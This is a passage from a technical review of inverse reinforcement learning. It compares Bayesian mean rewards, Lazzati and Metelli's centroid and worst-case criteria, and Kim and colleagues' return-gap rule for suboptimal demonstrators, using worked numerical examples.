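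One of their theorems shows that if the demonstrator is optimal and her whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's rule returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of that prior is a constant minus a multiple of the sparsity penalty, Σ|r|. An analyst who adds the penalty because it gives neat answers is therefore assuming that most things don't matter to the demonstrator.

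The most probable reward is not always a good summary, especially if several quite different rewards are nearly as likely. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small environment in which a high value on any one of three states would explain the same behaviour. They recommend the mean of the distribution and prove that a planner who uses it minimises her expected loss. For a fixed policy π, the value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the average value of π over all candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward:

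E[V(π; r)] = V(π; E[r])

The policy that is best under the mean reward therefore also has the highest expected value. In the environment with three possible goals, the mean reward gives some value to each goal, even though the demonstrator may care about only one.

In the three-action example, suppose the prior is uniform over normalised rewards and the demonstrator almost never errs. After the demonstrator has chosen a1 a moderate number of times, almost all feasible rewards explain the demonstrations about equally well, so the posterior probability is spread evenly over the four-sided region. The posterior mean is (11/18, 7/36, 7/36), or about (0.61, 0.19, 0.19). It gives a1 a smaller advantage than the margin rule does because the average includes rewards under which a1 is only slightly better than the alternatives.

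The mean has no simple formula for most priors, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm takes small random steps from one reward to the next and recomputes the optimal policy whenever the old one stops being optimal. They prove that with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the number of states.

They also tested the method in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator was a learner that stopped before it became optimal, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates had smaller errors than Ng and Russell's, both in the reward and in the resulting policy. But Ng and Russell's rule assumes an optimal demonstrator, and neither of these demonstrators was optimal. The Bayesian method's tolerance of mistakes may explain its advantage as much as its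 way of choosing among feasible rewards does.

### Best case, worst case and average

Lazzati and Metelli sort these rules by what they imply for an agent that must act in a new environment. Let F be the feasible reward set and gap(π, r) the suboptimality gap of policy π in the new environment if r is the true reward. Apart from the margin rules, which they treat separately, they distinguish three objectives:

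| Approach | Choose the policy π that minimises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | the minimum of gap(π, r) over r in F | Maximum-entropy IRL, most probable reward |
| Worst case | the maximum of gap(π, r) over bounded r in F | Lazzati and Metelli's robust method |
| Average | ∫ w(r) gap(π, r) dr over F, for some weights w | Ramachandran and Amir's mean reward |

A best-case method takes any reward from F and plans as if it were the true one, which works if the method happens to find the true reward or one close enough to it. When the demonstrator is optimal, F includes the constant reward. Every policy has a gap of zero under that reward, so every policy minimises the best-case objective. Any useful behaviour from these methods must therefore come from other features of the algorithm.

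Lazzati and Metelli favour the average, which is less optimistic than the best case and less cautious than the worst. But averaging requires choosing weights. Weighting all feasible rewards equally doesn't work because the feasible set F is unbounded, which makes the integral infinite. The usual solution is to limit reward values to between −1 and 1 and weight all rewards within those limits equally.

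This uniform prior makes some policies more likely than others, even though it seems neutral. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with an environment that has two states and two actions. In s1, the agent can stay or move to s2. In s2, both actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a prior that favored none of them would give each a probability of 1/4.

Suppose γ is very close to 1, so that only the place where the agent ends up matters. Let x be the reward for staying in s1, and let y and z be the rewards for the two actions in s2. The policy that stays in s1 and would take the first action in s2 is optimal if x ≥ y ≥ z. Since x, y and z are independent draws from the same distribution, all six orderings are equally likely, so this policy is optimal with probability 1/6. The same is true of the policy that stays in s1 but would take the second action in s2. The two policies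 that leave s1 are each optimal with probability 1/3, because s2 offers two chances of a high reward instead of one.

Under this prior, the demonstrator is therefore likely to go where she has more options. For soft-optimal demonstrators, the bias affects how evenly they are expected to choose between actions. With one state, two actions and a temperature of 1, the feasible rewards form a line. The prior gives this line a weight of 2 if the demonstrator chooses each action half the time, but about 1.31 (2 − log 2) if she chooses one of them two-thirds of the time.

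### A prior that treats policies alike

Lazzati and Metelli's replacement relies on another way to describe the feasible set. Every reward that makes a policy π optimal in all states has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + A(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of a state. The advantage A(s,a) compares an action with the best one available. It is zero for the action that π takes and zero or negative for the others. Instead of limiting r, they limit V and A. For each policy, the values can then range over an interval around zero, and the advantages of the actions it doesn't take can range from some lower limit to zero. Every policy has the same number of values and advantages to fill in.

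Turning values into rewards still introduces bias, because it changes the volume of the set by a factor of |det(I − γP_π)|, which depends on the policy. In the two-state example, this factor is (1 − γ)² for policies that stay in s1 and 1 − γ for those that leave, so the policies that leave would have far more weight when γ is close to 1. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the limit on V for each policy to cancel the factor exactly. The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models need no such adjustment, because in these models the policy determines all the advantages and only shifts the set.

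This makes the prior neutral about policies but not about rewards. The new prior also changes with the environment and the behavioural model, which would be strange for a belief about what a person wants. Lazzati and Metelli accept this, calling the prior a mathematical tool and not assuming that the demonstrator's reward was drawn from it. They also show that a prior built for one environment may not give policies equal weight in another. The original uniform prior looks less objectionable if the environment is random, because it gives every deterministic policy of an optimal demonstrator the same weight when averaged over all possible transition probabilities.

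Because planning with the mean reward minimises the average loss, the only remaining step is to find the mean of the feasible set under the new prior. Lazzati and Metelli call it the centroid. It needs no sampling. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages out to zero, and only the average advantage remains. After rescaling, the centroids are:

- For an optimal demonstrator, r(s,a) = 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for all others, in every state she visits.
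- For a soft-optimal demonstrator, r(s,a) = log π(a|s).
- For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, r(s,a) = log [π(a|s) / the largest π in s].

The demonstrator who always takes a1 thus gets (1, 0, 0) once more. For the one who mixes her actions, the centroids are:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Soft-optimal centroid | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Boltzmann-rational centroid | 0 | −1.25 | −1.95 |

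The two centroids differ by 0.36 for every action, so they are equivalent when there is only one state. With several states, the difference varies from state to state and can affect behaviour in a new environment. For example, a demonstrator might take either of two actions with equal probability in one state, but take the same action 99% of the time in another. The soft-optimal centroid gives a planner −0.69 per step in the first state and at best −0.01 in the second, so a planner that can choose between them will spend its time in the state where the demonstrator was predictable, whether or not she liked being there. The Boltzmann-rational centroid gives 0 in both states.

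The soft-optimal centroid is the reward with c = 0 from the first section. Lazzati and Metelli point out that earlier researchers considered this reward for imitation and found that it could fail in new environments. The centroid result adds a reason to use it anyway when no other information is available, because it shows that this reward minimises the average loss under a prior that treats policies equally.

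An analyst can also estimate the centroids without knowing the transition probabilities, by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action. For an optimal demonstrator, the estimate is exact once the record includes every state she visits, provided the analyst assigns each action in an unvisited state 1 divided by the number of actions. For the other two models, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, and more slowly when some actions are rare.

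### Replaying the demonstrator's actions

To illustrate how their rule behaves, Lazzati and Metelli simulated a 10-by-10 grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. The demonstrator takes a few steps to the right and then stops. In the new environment, the directions are reversed, so the action "right" moves the agent left, while staying works as before. Some simulations also made certain cells off-limits or changed the starting cell and the discount factor.

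A planner that used the centroid repeated the demonstrated actions wherever it could. It behaved much like a second policy, which Lazzati and Metelli designed so that its occupancy measure in the new grid was as close as possible to the demonstrator's in the old grid. The main difference was that the second policy gave more weight to the cells where the demonstrator had spent more time. The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational centroids gave similar results when the demonstrator chose at random among several actions.

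Whether this counts as generalising depends on why the demonstrator acted as she did. In the earlier example where destinations swap, the true reward was 1 for taking action a, which at first led to s1. Another demonstrator might instead receive 1/9 for every step she spends in s1. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking a is worth 1 to her as well, so the two demonstrators behave identically. At temperature 1, they also have the same centroid, which is −0.31 for a, −1.31 for b and 0 in s1 and s2, where there is nothing left to choose. When the destinations swap, a planner with this reward still takes a. The first demonstrator would do the same, but the second would take b to reach s1.

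The prior leads to this result because it treats high and low values for each state as equally likely. V therefore averages out to zero, which removes any preference the demonstrator might have about where she ends up and leaves only her preferences among actions. An observer who thinks people usually act to get somewhere would have reason to reject this prior.

A copied policy gives no instructions for a cell that the demonstrator never visited, but a planner using the centroid can find its way back to familiar cells and around forbidden ones. In the reversed grid, the planner can earn the full reward at every step by going to the cell where the demonstrator stopped and staying there, which is what she would want if that cell was her goal. But the simulations didn't give the demonstrator a true reward and measure how much of it the planner lost, so they don't test whether this rule does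 better than the others.

### Preparing for the worst reward

The worst-case criterion needs no weights at all. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli let x stand for whatever the observer has to decide, such as a policy or an estimate, and L(r, x) for the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward. They recommend the x that minimises

max over r in F of L(r, x)

They argue that this is the natural choice when the observer knows that the true reward is in F but has no probabilities for its members. This minimum is the measure of ambiguity from the previous section, and they call it the uninformativeness of the data. If it is too large, the observer should gather more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

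Several established imitation algorithms already work this way. They look for a policy that would earn almost as much as the demonstrator under every reward in some large class, such as all weighted sums of certain features. In the demonstrator's own environment, copying her achieves this, so there is no need to choose among the rewards.

Suppose, for example, that only two rewards are feasible, (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). An agent that always takes a1 loses at most 0.1. It does slightly better by taking a1 with probability 10/11 and a2 otherwise, which limits the loss to 1/11, or about 0.09, under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli use almost the same example but recommend an equal mixture of a1 and a2. That mixture would lose 0.5 if the first reward were true, so it is best only when the second reward is 0 for a1.

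If the task is to name a reward, the criterion selects the point whose greatest distance from any feasible reward is smallest. In the three-action example, with ordinary straight-line distance, this point is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which is about 0.41 from all four corners and no farther from any other feasible reward. It is feasible here, but with a differently shaped F or another measure of distance, the chosen reward may lie outside F. Lazzati and Metelli find this surprising, since almost all earlier work tried to recover a feasible reward.

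They provide an efficient algorithm for estimating how much better one policy is than another for the person whose reward is unknown. The algorithm finds the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint, so the worst possible error is half the distance between them. Finding the two extremes is a convex problem, and the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the environment.

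The test uses a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles, which a simulated person, Alice, values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Always steering right is worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. The algorithm isn't given her values. It receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories. The differences consistent with this feedback range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm estimates the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst possible error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could give an error of up to 1.64. The estimate's actual error is only 0.19, but the range includes both negative and positive numbers, so Alice's feedback doesn't settle which policy she prefers.

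Planning in a new environment is harder. For a fixed policy, the gap is a convex function of the reward, and maximising a convex function over a set with many corners can take too long to be practical. The set of rewards also needs limits. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli describe a case where, without limits, every policy could lose an infinite amount, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. Limiting all rewards to values between −1 and 1 solves this, but it isn't clear what bias these particular limits introduce.

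They also warn in that paper that the criterion may be too cautious. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, and the corners include the least believable rewards. Suppose a1 is no longer available and the agent must choose between a2 and a3. The worst case for taking a2 is (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the worst case for taking a3 is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Both rewards include a tie with a1, which a long record makes implausible. Yet they determine the answer, which is to toss a coin and accept a possible loss of 1/4.

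The average rule ranks a2 and a3 equally, and so does the margin rule unless the analyst supplies a loss that separates them. Swapping the names of a2 and a3 changes neither the demonstrations nor the feasible set, so any rule that depends only on these must rank the two actions equally. Ranking one above the other requires other information, such as the behaviour of someone known to do worse than the demonstrator.

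## How does a baseline policy rank the candidates?

If someone is known to do worse than the demonstrator, their behaviour can help an observer choose among the feasible rewards. A candidate reward that gives the weaker policy as much as it gives the demonstrator doesn't explain what the demonstrator did better. Kim and colleagues turn this into a selection rule. They call the weaker policy the baseline and assume that it is substantially worse than the demonstrators. Among the feasible rewards, they pick the one that maximises

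r·(d̄ − d_base)

where d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and d_base is the baseline's occupancy measure. This quantity is the return gap: how much more the demonstrators earn than the baseline under the candidate r. An analyst with no natural baseline can use the uniform policy, which picks every action equally often.

In the example with one state and three actions, the demonstrator always takes a1 and the uniform baseline takes each action a third of the time. The four corners of the feasible set then score as follows:

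| Feasible reward | Demonstrator earns | Baseline earns | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The reward (1, 0, 0) ranks first, and the margin rule also picks it. The degenerate reward ranks last. A baseline that always takes a3 would separate the two middle rewards, with a gap of 1/2 for the first and 0 for the second. But (1, 0, 0) would still rank first, and it gives a2 and a3 the same value.

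In the commuter example, the demonstrator is the prompt commuter, and the baseline is the hesitant one, who goes to the office only half the time when she is at home. Compared with the hesitant commuter, the prompt commuter spends 0.082 more of her discounted time staying at the office, 0.009 more going there, and 0.091 less staying at home. Since rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, the return gap is largest when the whole reward is on staying at the office, which is the prompt commuter's original reward.

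The rule would still choose the original reward if the shaped reward from the first section were the commuter's true one. Shaping does not change the return gap, so the normalisation decides between the two. The shaped reward includes −10 for leaving the office. Adding 10 to every reward makes them all non-negative, but they then sum to 39, and dividing by 39 shrinks the return gap from 0.082 to 0.002. The original reward wins because it is divided by a smaller total, which is not evidence of what she enjoys.

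Because the return gap is linear in r, at least one corner of a flat-sided set always maximizes it. The rule therefore tends to select extreme rewards that are zero almost everywhere, unless the constraints prevent it. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid is instead in the middle of a set. For the prompt commuter, it rewards going to the office as much as staying there.

### Earlier comparisons with weaker policies

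The last of the three methods in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* compares the demonstrator with a random policy. It covers the case where the observer has access only to sampled trajectories. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) classify all three methods as maximum-margin methods and note that the last one still needs the transition probabilities.

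As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with one randomly generated policy. It picks the reward that maximises the demonstrator's lead over that policy, finds the best policy for this reward, adds it to the list of comparison policies, and repeats. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with each weight between −1 and 1. The tutorial *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* (2024) writes the objective as

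maximise Σ over i of p(V(demonstrator) − V(πᵢ))

where p leaves a positive lead unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a constant, as a penalty for rewards under which the demonstrator loses.

In the first round, this method is the return-gap rule with a random baseline, but it doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal or nearly optimal. In later rounds, the comparison policies are the best policies for earlier reward guesses, so they become harder to beat. Kim and colleagues keep one weak baseline throughout and use separate constraints to exclude rewards that conflict with the demonstrations.

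Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, make the comparison into a contest between two players. An apprentice chooses a policy ψ, and the environment chooses a reward to make the apprentice look as bad as possible next to the expert:

max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The vectors μ(ψ) and μ_E hold the discounted feature totals of the apprentice and the expert. The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1, the same normalisation that Kim and colleagues apply to rewards. For a fixed ψ, the environment's best choice is the reward with the largest gap between the expert's return and the apprentice's.

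The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current reward, then lowers the weights most on the features where that policy does best relative to the expert. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Although the environment picks a reward at every step, the game doesn't settle which reward is right. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the environment moves first. The apprentice then responds with the best policy for the chosen reward, so the environment should choose the reward under which the expert has the smallest suboptimality gap. If the expert is optimal under several of the allowed rewards, all of them are optimal choices for the environment. The apprentice learns to perform as well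 as the expert and the contrast between them disappears, which can't happen with a fixed weak baseline.

Syed and Schapire wanted a good policy, and their game can produce one that beats the expert. They tested it in a driving simulator with three features, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving fast. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's features, reproduced this driving, with 2.23 collisions per second. The game-playing apprentice drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road. It could do so because requiring non-negative weights builds in the assumption that collisions are bad and speed is good. If an analyst is unsure of these signs and includes each feature and its negative, the apprentice merely mimics the expert.

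### Constraints from imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator k her own declared bound εₖ, and a reward is feasible if every demonstrator's suboptimality gap stays within her bound:

max over d of r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k

where the maximum is over all achievable occupancies. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the feasible set is the intersection of what remains.

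The maximum over all policies makes this condition look hard to check, but it becomes linear with the help of one extra number v(s) for each state. A reward r is feasible exactly when some v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as anything a policy can earn from s. The sum in the second condition is then an upper limit on what any policy can earn overall, so if a demonstrator comes within εₖ of this limit, she also comes within εₖ of the best policy. In the other direction, if r is feasible, its optimal value function meets both conditions.

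Adding the return gap as the objective gives a linear program in r and v, with one variable for each state-action pair and one for each state. An environment with 400 states and five actions needs 2,400 variables, which ordinary solvers handle easily.

A poor demonstrator can supply information that a perfect one can't. Suppose that a second demonstrator joins the three-action example and takes a1 in 70% of cases, a2 in 20% and a3 in 10%, with a declared bound of 0.2. Her constraint is

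0.3r1 − 0.2r2 − 0.1r3 ≤ 0.2

Under (1, 0, 0) the second demonstrator's gap would be 0.3, so this reward is no longer feasible. Her mistakes can't lose as much reward as it implies. The average demonstrator now has occupancy (0.85, 0.1, 0.05), and with a uniform baseline the return-gap rule picks (0.8, 0.2, 0). This reward ranks a2 above a3 because the second demonstrator takes a2 more often, so giving value to a2 brings her within her bound while taking the least reward away from a1. The data don't require this ranking, since (0.75, 0, 0.25) is also feasible. The rule passes over that reward because its return gap is 0.32, compared with 0.37 for (0.8, 0.2, 0).

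*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that suboptimal experts can significantly shrink the feasible set when an optimal one is also present. Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. A new demonstrator can never enlarge an intersection, and they prove that she makes it strictly smaller exactly when

ε′ < max over feasible r of gap(d′, r)

Here d′ is her occupancy, ε′ is her bound, and gap(d′, r) is her suboptimality gap under r. In other words, her gap must exceed ε′ under at least one reward that was feasible before.

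They also give a simpler test. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, |Z| the number of pairs in it, and α the share of time that the new demonstrator spends elsewhere. The set of candidate rewards shrinks if ε′ < α/|Z|. This is because all earlier demonstrators are optimal under the reward that gives 1/|Z| to each visited pair and nothing to the rest, but the new one loses α/|Z| under it, which exceeds her bound ε′ and rules that reward out. In the example, |Z| = 1 and α = 0.3, so any bound below 0.3 is enough. The test becomes very demanding in larger environments. With 500 visited pairs and α = 0.1, the bound would have to be below 0.0002.

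### How far the remaining rewards can be from the truth

Let d* be the occupancy of an agent that is optimal under the true reward. The observer never sees this agent. Kim and colleagues measure the error of the feasible set by the largest gap that d* has under any reward in the set. Their two recovery theorems give upper limits on this error, assuming that the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward.

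The first limit depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour:

worst-case error ≤ min over (d, ε) of (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

where (d, ε) ranges over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancies and bounds. An averaged occupancy has a gap of at most the averaged bound. Replacing it with d* changes earnings by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the two, because no reward exceeds 1.

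The other theorem is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but cover different parts of the task. To guarantee an error of at most δ, every reward r̃ under which d* has a gap above δ must conflict with some demonstrator. This is the case if there is a reward r′ that makes d* optimal and a demonstrator k with

(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0 and εₖ − δ ≤ gap(dₖ, r′) ≤ εₖ

Under r′, the demonstrator has almost used up her bound. Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal agent's lead over her. Adding the pieces gives

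gap(dₖ, r̃) = gap(d*, r̃) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + gap(dₖ, r′) > δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ

so r̃ breaks her constraint and can't be feasible. For a fixed δ above zero, if suitable demonstrators exist for all the wrong rewards, a finite number of them is enough. An analyst can't check the condition from the data, however, because it involves d*. It also fails if the declared bounds are much looser than the demonstrators' real gaps.

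Coverage alone can't achieve exact recovery, although Kim and colleagues describe their results as giving conditions for it under sufficient coverage. Suppose the smallest declared bound is 0.1, and mix 10% of any wrong reward with 90% of the constant reward. A policy's gap under the wrong reward is at most 1, so every demonstrator's gap under the mixture is at most 0.1, and the mixture is feasible. But d*'s gap under the mixture is still a tenth of its gap under the wrong reward. Adding more demonstrators with the same bounds won't rule out this mixture. Unless d* is optimal under every reward, the error reaches zero only if at least one declared bound is zero.

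Both theorems concern the feasible set, not the reward that the return-gap rule picks from it, and the difference can be large. Suppose that the true reward in the three-action example is (1, 0, 0), that one demonstrator splits her time equally between a1 and a2, and that another splits hers equally between a1 and a3. Both have a true gap of 1/2 and declare it correctly. The feasible set then contains every reward with r2 and r3 at most 2/3. It includes (0, 2/3, 1/3), under which a1 has reward 0, so the worst-case error is 2/3. But the average demonstrator takes a1 half the time, and with a uniform baseline the return-gap rule picks the true reward, (1, 0, 0). Neither theorem gives conditions under which the rule will do so.

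### Two further constraints

Kim and colleagues also suggest two ways to shrink the set before picking from it. One is a coverage margin, which requires actions that no demonstrator took to look worse by some amount η:

v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ η for every pair that no demonstrator visits

In the original three-action example, with one optimal demonstrator and η = 0.2, a1 must beat both alternatives by at least 0.2. This removes every corner with a tie.

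For any policy with occupancy d, the margin guarantees that

gap(d, r) ≥ η × (share of time on unvisited pairs) − min over k of εₖ

If the margin η is 0.5 and the smallest declared bound is 0.1, a policy that spends half its time on unvisited pairs has a gap of at least 0.15. With η = 0.1, this lower bound on the gap would be negative and therefore useless, so the margin has to be large compared with the declared bounds. Using the margin also assumes that demonstrators avoided an action because it was bad. If none of them knew about the best action, the margin would penalize it.

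The other constraint uses comparisons between demonstrators. If demonstrator i is known to outperform demonstrator j by at least εᵢⱼ, then

r·(dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ εᵢⱼ

Margins add up along a chain of comparisons. If Ann beats Ben by at least 0.1 and Ben beats Carl by at least 0.2, the returns of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 under every feasible reward. A constant reward gives all policies the same return, so a single comparison with a positive margin excludes it.

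Suppose the demonstrator who mixes her actions 70/20/10 is known to do at least 0.1 worse than the one who always takes a1. This excludes both the constant reward and (1/2, 1/2, 0), under which she would do only 0.05 worse. The return-gap rule uses a baseline in a similar way, but doesn't require the size of the difference as an input. It assumes that the true difference is as large as the other constraints allow, which is the same kind of assumption that margin rules make about the demonstrator's preferences.

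### When many poor demonstrators outvote a good one

Maximum-entropy methods can also handle several demonstrators by giving each a separate temperature and finding the reward that makes all their choices most likely. Kim and colleagues construct a case where this fails because the poor demonstrators outnumber the good one.

There are two actions and the true optimum is to take a1. One good demonstrator takes a1 in 99% of cases and has a declared bound of 0.01. Another m demonstrators always take a2, with a declared bound of 1, which allows any behaviour at all. We set the good demonstrator's temperature to 0.1 and the others' to 1, so that the model treats her choices as more deliberate. If Δ stands for r1 − r2 and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logarithm of the likelihood is

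0.99 log σ(10Δ) + 0.01 log σ(−10Δ) + m log σ(−Δ)

The m demonstrators who take a2 lower Δ. With 27 of them, the most likely reward makes a2 better than a1 by more than 0.5. Higher temperatures for the poor demonstrators only raise the number needed for this result, as long as they are finite and fixed in advance.

The feasible set doesn't depend on this count. The 27 poor demonstrators don't restrict it, and the good demonstrator's bound limits a2's advantage over a1 to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. By the first recovery theorem, the error is at most 0.03.

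But the return-gap rule can go wrong on these data. On average, the 28 demonstrators take a1 only 3.5% of the time. A uniform baseline takes it half the time, so the return gap grows as a2 becomes more valuable, and the rule picks the feasible reward that favours a2 the most. That reward prefers a2 by just 0.01, a tiny error by Kim and colleagues' measure, but a planner that optimises it would take a2 every time. The baseline here is better than the average demonstrator, which violates the rule's central assumption. With a baseline that always takes a2, the rule would pick the reward (1, 0) and the planner would take a1.

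A similar example concerns ranking methods such as T-REX, which learn from pairs of trajectories when someone has said which is better. In these methods, the probability that i ranks above j is σ(r·dᵢ − r·dⱼ), so larger differences in reward make the observed ranking more likely. There are three actions and four demonstrators:

| Demonstrators | Behaviour | Declared bound |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always a1 | 0 |
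| Two | a1 in 1% of cases, otherwise a2 | 0.99 |
| One | Always a3 | 1 |

The true reward is (1, 0, 0), and the ranking data correctly place each of the other three demonstrators above the one who takes a3. Under the true reward, the combined probability of these three comparisons is 0.5025² × 0.731, or about 0.18. Under (0, 1, 0) it is 0.729² × 0.5, or about 0.27, the highest for any normalised reward. Two of the three comparisons involve someone who mostly takes a2, so the method gives a2 all the reward and a1 none. The feasible set excludes this answer because the first demonstrator's bound of zero requires a1 to be at least as good as every other action.

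Kim and colleagues prove with these examples that both kinds of estimator can be wrong by a constant amount even when their own upper limit on the set's error is arbitrarily small. In both examples, though, the declared bounds show which demonstrator to trust. The ranking method lacks a comparison showing that the first demonstrator is better than the two who favour a2, and adding one between her and either of them would make a1 the best action again. If someone had wrongly declared a bound of zero for a demonstrator who takes a2, the constraints would have forced the wrong answer.

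### Learning from recorded trajectories

The linear program needs a table of all states and actions, which is impossible for large problems. Kim and colleagues therefore also train two neural networks, one for the reward r and one for the state values v, on recorded trajectories. They estimate each demonstrator's occupancy by counting how often a pair of state and action appears at each step t, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t. The networks then minimise

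−r·(average d̂ₖ − d̂_base)

\+ λ_sub × average over k of ρ((1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − r·d̂ₖ − εₖ)

\+ λ_bell × average over recorded (s,a) of ρ(r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s))

Hats mark estimates from the data, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the recorded next states. The first line is the return gap with its sign reversed, so minimising the loss widens the gap. The second line adds a penalty when a demonstrator falls short of the best achievable return by more than her bound. The third line penalises values lower than the reward for an action plus the value of what follows. The function ρ is zero when a constraint holds and rises with the violation. Kim and colleagues square the violation, so exceeding a bound by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss before weighting.

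This form weakens the constraints, because a large enough return gap can compensate for breaking them, depending on the weights λ_sub and λ_bell. The third line also covers only recorded pairs, so v may be too low where an unrecorded action would be better. A demonstrator may then seem closer to optimal than she is.

When the bounds εₖ are unknown, as they often are, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring the penalties and the results on held-out data. They acknowledge that finding a more principled way to choose the bounds remains an open problem.

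If the analyst doesn't need an explicit reward, one network can replace the two. It learns only the advantage A(s,a), which is never positive. A demonstrator's suboptimality gap is the negative of her average advantage, and the return gap is the difference between the demonstrators' average advantage and the baseline's. Shaping doesn't change advantages, so the analyst doesn't have to choose among shaped rewards. For the same reason, she can't use the network to plan in an environment with different transitions. Kim and colleagues used this version in a small language-model experiment.

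### A grid with portals

The main test of the linear program uses a 20-by-20 grid. An agent starts in a random cell and tries to reach one corner by moving up, down, left or right. The grid also has 20 portals. At a portal's entrance, a fifth action, "in", takes the agent to that portal's exit elsewhere in the grid. Anywhere else, "in" leaves the agent where it is. An optimal agent knows what to do at every entrance. The simulated demonstrators know only some of the portals and otherwise take the best route that ignores them.

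In one version of the test, the demonstrators get better. The first knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on until the twentieth knows them all. In the other version, each demonstrator knows just one portal, a different one each time, so more demonstrators cover more portals without any of them being good. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, used a discount factor of 0.95, and repeated everything on 20 random maps. The error is the gap that the optimal agent has under the recovered reward:

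| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly good | Return gap on the feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly good | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Return gap on the feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy and the constraint-based method differ most when each demonstrator knows only one portal. At each entrance, 19 of the 20 demonstrators don't know the portal. Maximum entropy fits their combined behaviour and barely improves with more demonstrators, whereas the constraint-based method's error falls by almost 90%. Maximum entropy may have been at a disadvantage because its temperature was fixed at 1 for everyone, which may not suit demonstrators who follow definite routes. The ranking method did worse than both, and Kim and colleagues left it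 out of the reported results.

A serious weakness of this error measure is that a constant reward would have zero error, and even a random reward would have a low one. The rewards sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, so if they are spread at random, the largest is usually below 0.01, and no policy's gap can exceed the largest reward. A low error therefore shows only that the recovered reward doesn't contradict optimal behaviour. Testing whether the reward is useful would require planning with it and measuring how quickly the resulting agent reaches the corner.

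The feasible set alone can't explain the low errors either. Kim and colleagues gave all demonstrators the same bound of 0.1, even the one who knew every portal. One possible reward is a constant plus a bonus for standing still in the middle of the grid, scaled so that the sum is still 1. The demonstrators and the optimal agent all forgo this bonus, so they all have the same gap. If the bonus makes that gap exactly 0.1, the reward is feasible and has an error of 0.1, however many demonstrators there are. The errors of 0.002 and 0.043 are below this, so the choice of a reward within the set must have contributed to the low errors.

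Kim and colleagues didn't compare the return gap with any other way of choosing a reward from the feasible set. Their maximum-entropy baseline doesn't use that set, so its higher error could come from the missing constraints, the fixed temperature or the lack of a baseline policy. A direct test would use the same demonstrators and bounds to choose three rewards, one by the return gap, one by a margin rule and one from the middle of the set, and then plan with each.

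## Can a reference policy fix the zero point of the reward or describe default behaviour?

A baseline policy can rank candidate rewards because the analyst knows that it does worse than the demonstrators. A reference policy μ has two other uses, and neither requires it to do worse. It can set the zero point of the reward in every state, which picks one reward from a class of rewards that all produce the same behaviour. It can also describe what the demonstrator would do by default, if she had nothing to gain, so that the reward only has to explain her departures from it. Only the second use changes the behavioural model, so the same μ can lead to quite different rewards in the two roles.

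### An action that earns nothing

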